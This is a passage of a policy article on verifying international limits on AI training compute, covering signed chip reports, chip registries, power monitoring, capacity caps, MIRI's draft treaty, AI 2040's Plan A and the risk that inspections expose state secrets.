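The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway. Someone would have to guard the building against hidden transmitters and other connections, which Cankaya and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

### Signed reports from chips

Another approach is to build the measuring device into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor the data and instructions going in and out. This processor would sign its reports with a secret key, which the enclosure would erase if anyone tried to open it. Software could combine the reports from many chips into a statement such as "this model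 was trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP" without revealing the exact figure.

These reports could replace much of the other checking, but only if both sides trust the second processor. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing its full design and letting all parties monitor its manufacture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers it plausible that a state could break into individual chips in a specialised laboratory, but not that it could do so economically for thousands of chips. A flaw deliberately inserted during manufacture would be more serious because it could affect an entire production run. The paper therefore recommends a standard similar to that of nuclear inspections, under which tampering should leave evidence but need not be impossible.

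Part of the technology already exists. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys installed at the factory and can sign reports about its software. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that the protected mode of current chips did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips, and frontier training uses thousands.

### Finding undeclared chips

None of these methods helps with a chip whose location inspectors don't know. A chip registry would give every AI chip an identifier when it leaves the factory and record each change of owner or location until the chip is destroyed. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this practical. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*.

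Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, argues that the existing stock will still matter as new production grows, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. If 100,000 H100s are missing, they can perform the same training run whether the world has two million others or 200 million.

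Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a request, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds proves that the key is at most 300 km from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The test fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it elsewhere, because it only locates the key. It also cannot find a chip whose owner never registered it.

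Power and satellite evidence can reveal large sites that are missing from the registry. By Epoch AI's method of estimating power, 100,000 H100s use about 138 MW, which requires large power connections and produces heat that infrared cameras may detect. Smaller sites are harder to detect, since 1,000 H100s use only about 1.4 MW and 16 use 22 kW. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of BLOOM, an earlier language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The training used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW, which is about what 110 H100s would use. Power records alone also cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulations or other heavy computing, and the taxonomy found no published study of how often they would give false alarms.

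Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search mainly for secret data centres, because a training run can increasingly be split across several sites, each of which might be too small to attract attention. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras so that none could be removed unnoticed. Unlike inspectors working inside an AI company, they would not have to read code or internal messages.

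People may also know about a site that is missing from every registry. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification. It is uncertain how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

### Why a cap on owned capacity is simpler

A state or company could accept a capacity cap, which limits the chips it owns instead of what it does with them. Inspectors would have to find and count the chips, but they would not have to classify workloads, re-run them, tap networks or collect signed reports on training. The rule would still have to convert different chips into a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, and specify whether rented chips count towards the owner's total, the user's or both.

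A capacity cap has the disadvantage of restricting customer use and medical research as much as the training of dangerous models. If an agreement used only a capacity cap to prevent any developer from performing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, each developer could have no more than about 5,300 H100s, assuming 60% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had more than 300 times that capacity at the end of 2025.

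A much higher cap would limit growth without closing existing services, but it would let a developer use its entire fleet for one large run. Inspectors could combine the two approaches by letting small clusters operate unmonitored and verifying workloads only on larger ones, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes.

### What has been built and what is only designed

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" means that functional prototypes or production systems exist, and "near-term" means that only engineering work remains. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that there is no clear path to one. The ratings in this table come from that paper unless the table names another source.

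| Method | What exists | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Similar inspections under nuclear agreements | Currently deployable |
| Whistleblower programmes | Precedents in other fields | Ready to implement, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Power monitoring | Meters at data centres | Currently deployable for coarse detection |
| Workload classification | Classifiers tested on cooperative users | Currently deployable with cooperation; near-term against evasion |
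| Chip registry | Trade data on chip shipments | Near-term |
| Remote location checks | Signing features in some chips | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong tamper resistance |
| Bandwidth limits | Ordinary network equipment | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Partial re-running | Research protocols | Requires R&D |
| Secure gateway | Design and software simulation | A few months' work for a small team to build a demonstration, according to Cankaya and colleagues |
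| On-chip counting of operations | Designs, and counters meant for debugging | Requires R&D |

The methods in the upper half of the table mostly help to find chips. Those that would verify a training run in detail are less mature, so a capacity cap could start much sooner than a limit between states on training compute.

The estimate for the secure gateway covers only a demonstration device, not protection for a whole data centre. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical external link carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues say other engineers have run comparable traffic-cleaning equipment at that speed, so the main uncertainty is whether the parts will work together against a determined opponent. They want specialists to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

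Experts disagree most about signed reports from chips. Petrie and colleagues, who propose the technology, are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips have the feature. These estimates differ partly because adding a device to old chips is faster than waiting for new ones to replace them. The UN board found estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

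Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that states could circumvent the technical layers until there is substantial progress. Their paper had not yet been formally peer reviewed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, also describes workable approaches and argues that research now could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

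### MIRI's draft international agreement

MIRI's draft treaty would stop the development of superintelligent AI, potentially for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. It combines limits on training with a limit on unmonitored chips:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited above this amount |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited above this amount |
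| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | Above this amount, requires approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| A cluster of AI chips | Capacity of 16 H100s | Must be in a monitored facility if larger |

MIRI describes the numbers as guesses. They are strict by current standards, and training DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal under them. For operations in different number formats, the developer must count either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so it could not lower its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

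Under the verification plan, the coalition would first search for existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, power data and surprise inspections. It would then track every new chip from the factory. Scher and colleagues explain in the conference version that inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips and would check whether they were being used to train models or to run existing ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some inspections and allow more kinds of use.

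MIRI expects the 16-chip limit to make an illegal training run on unmonitored hardware "infeasibly slow", but this is true only for the highest of the treaty's compute limits. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, six months to reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training of an existing model, and 18 days to reach 10²². The treaty also limits a small cluster's memory to 1,280 GB, which would make it harder to retrain a very large model there. Even so, inspectors could not rely on the chip limit alone to enforce the two lower compute limits.

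Better algorithms would weaken the limit further. If they made training three times as efficient each year, the coalition would have to lower the 16-chip threshold to about five chips after one year and two after two years. Eventually it would have to monitor home computers. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that makes AI training more efficient, and hopes to verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. It believes this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, as evidence of secret research.

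The draft gives its two initial leaders, the United States and China, a great deal of control. They would make up the Executive Council, which would approve surprise inspections and can take proactive decisions only by consensus. If approving an inspection counts as such a decision, either country could block inspections on its own territory.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree on what Axios' *First look* calls a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would develop AI gradually, delaying superintelligence until 2040. Unlike MIRI, which would halt progress, Plan A would let it continue under supervision.

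According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief summary, auditors would track 98.5% of chips in monitored data centres called "whitesites". The plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology and assumes that about ten years will pass before anyone can build up enough computing power that nobody can track.

The remaining 1.5% could still be many chips. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, for example, 300,000 would be untracked. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two hours and 10²⁷ in about 14 weeks. A hidden project of this size would break MIRI's agreement completely. It might matter less under Plan A if the legal projects used millions of chips and stayed well ahead.

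Part of the plan is to convert existing data centres so that they can run trained models but not train new ones. One way, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, would be to divide the chips into groups with slow connections between them. The equipment still has to be built. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Plan A's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, list "inference-only retrofit kits" among the things hardware engineers could help build.

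Restricting a data centre to inference would not by itself enforce a cap on research compute, because AI agents can do research by running an existing model. Inspectors would need to know which model was running and for what purpose. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests that Amodo's verification tools might support a more specific claim, that the model running on certain chips has passed agreed tests. Verifying this would also help to check compliance with Amodei's waiting period for using new models in research.

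Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to calling this system "trustless" because the two governments would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the rules for classifying work and the body that settles disputes. He adds that Plan A would need declarations and retrofits for about 99% of the world's AI compute, and that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. His list is a fair correction to the word "trustless", but it doesn't show that the plan would fail. Baker and colleagues want several independent layers because no single one is fully reliable.

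### Does better verification expose more secrets?

An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on security policy, argues that each additional step to verify limits on AI may also reveal something valuable. It compares this to the conflict over inspections for a nuclear test ban. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were meant to help because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

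The conflict is more serious for some technologies than for others. The article cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from outside. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to enter a factory full of legitimate commercial secrets. AI data centres lie between the two, because they are large and visible, but the same chips may serve customers, train models and do military work. A rival could use records of chip numbers, connections and utilisation to work out how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

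The usual approach is to let a party prove compliance without revealing its secrets. The secure gateway would give inspectors hashes instead of data, and the enclosure proposed by Petrie and colleagues would confirm that a total was below the limit without revealing it. The UN board also suggests tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors, which could not reveal the contents of a computation, and neutral data centres that both sides build and guard. It adds that the confidential computing features of current chips are unlikely to withstand attacks by every state.

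War on the Rocks accepts the aim but doubts it can be achieved against a state. Even minimal reports could, over time, reveal how often a laboratory trains new models, especially when combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Better analysis therefore helps inspectors detect violations but also increases what they can learn by accident.

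Less frequent reporting would reduce the leak, since daily yes-or-no answers could reveal the start and end of every large run, while a single yearly answer reveals very little. But a yearly answer may come too late to stop a forbidden run, because a large data centre can exceed MIRI's main limit within hours. Slow reporting would probably be much less of a problem for a cap on total compute per year. A capacity cap would protect training methods best because inspectors would only count chips, although those counts would still reveal how much computing power a state has.

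States may also fear that a monitoring device could switch off their chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that remote disabling would give the few countries that produce chips power over everyone else. Verification doesn't require remote disabling, and Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the monitoring devices.

Better technology can make an agreement less burdensome, but both sides still need a reason to want one. According to War on the Rocks, a state is likely to accept monitoring if it thinks any lead will be small and temporary. A state that expects a lasting advantage from reaching advanced AI first would gain little from showing its rival how close it was.
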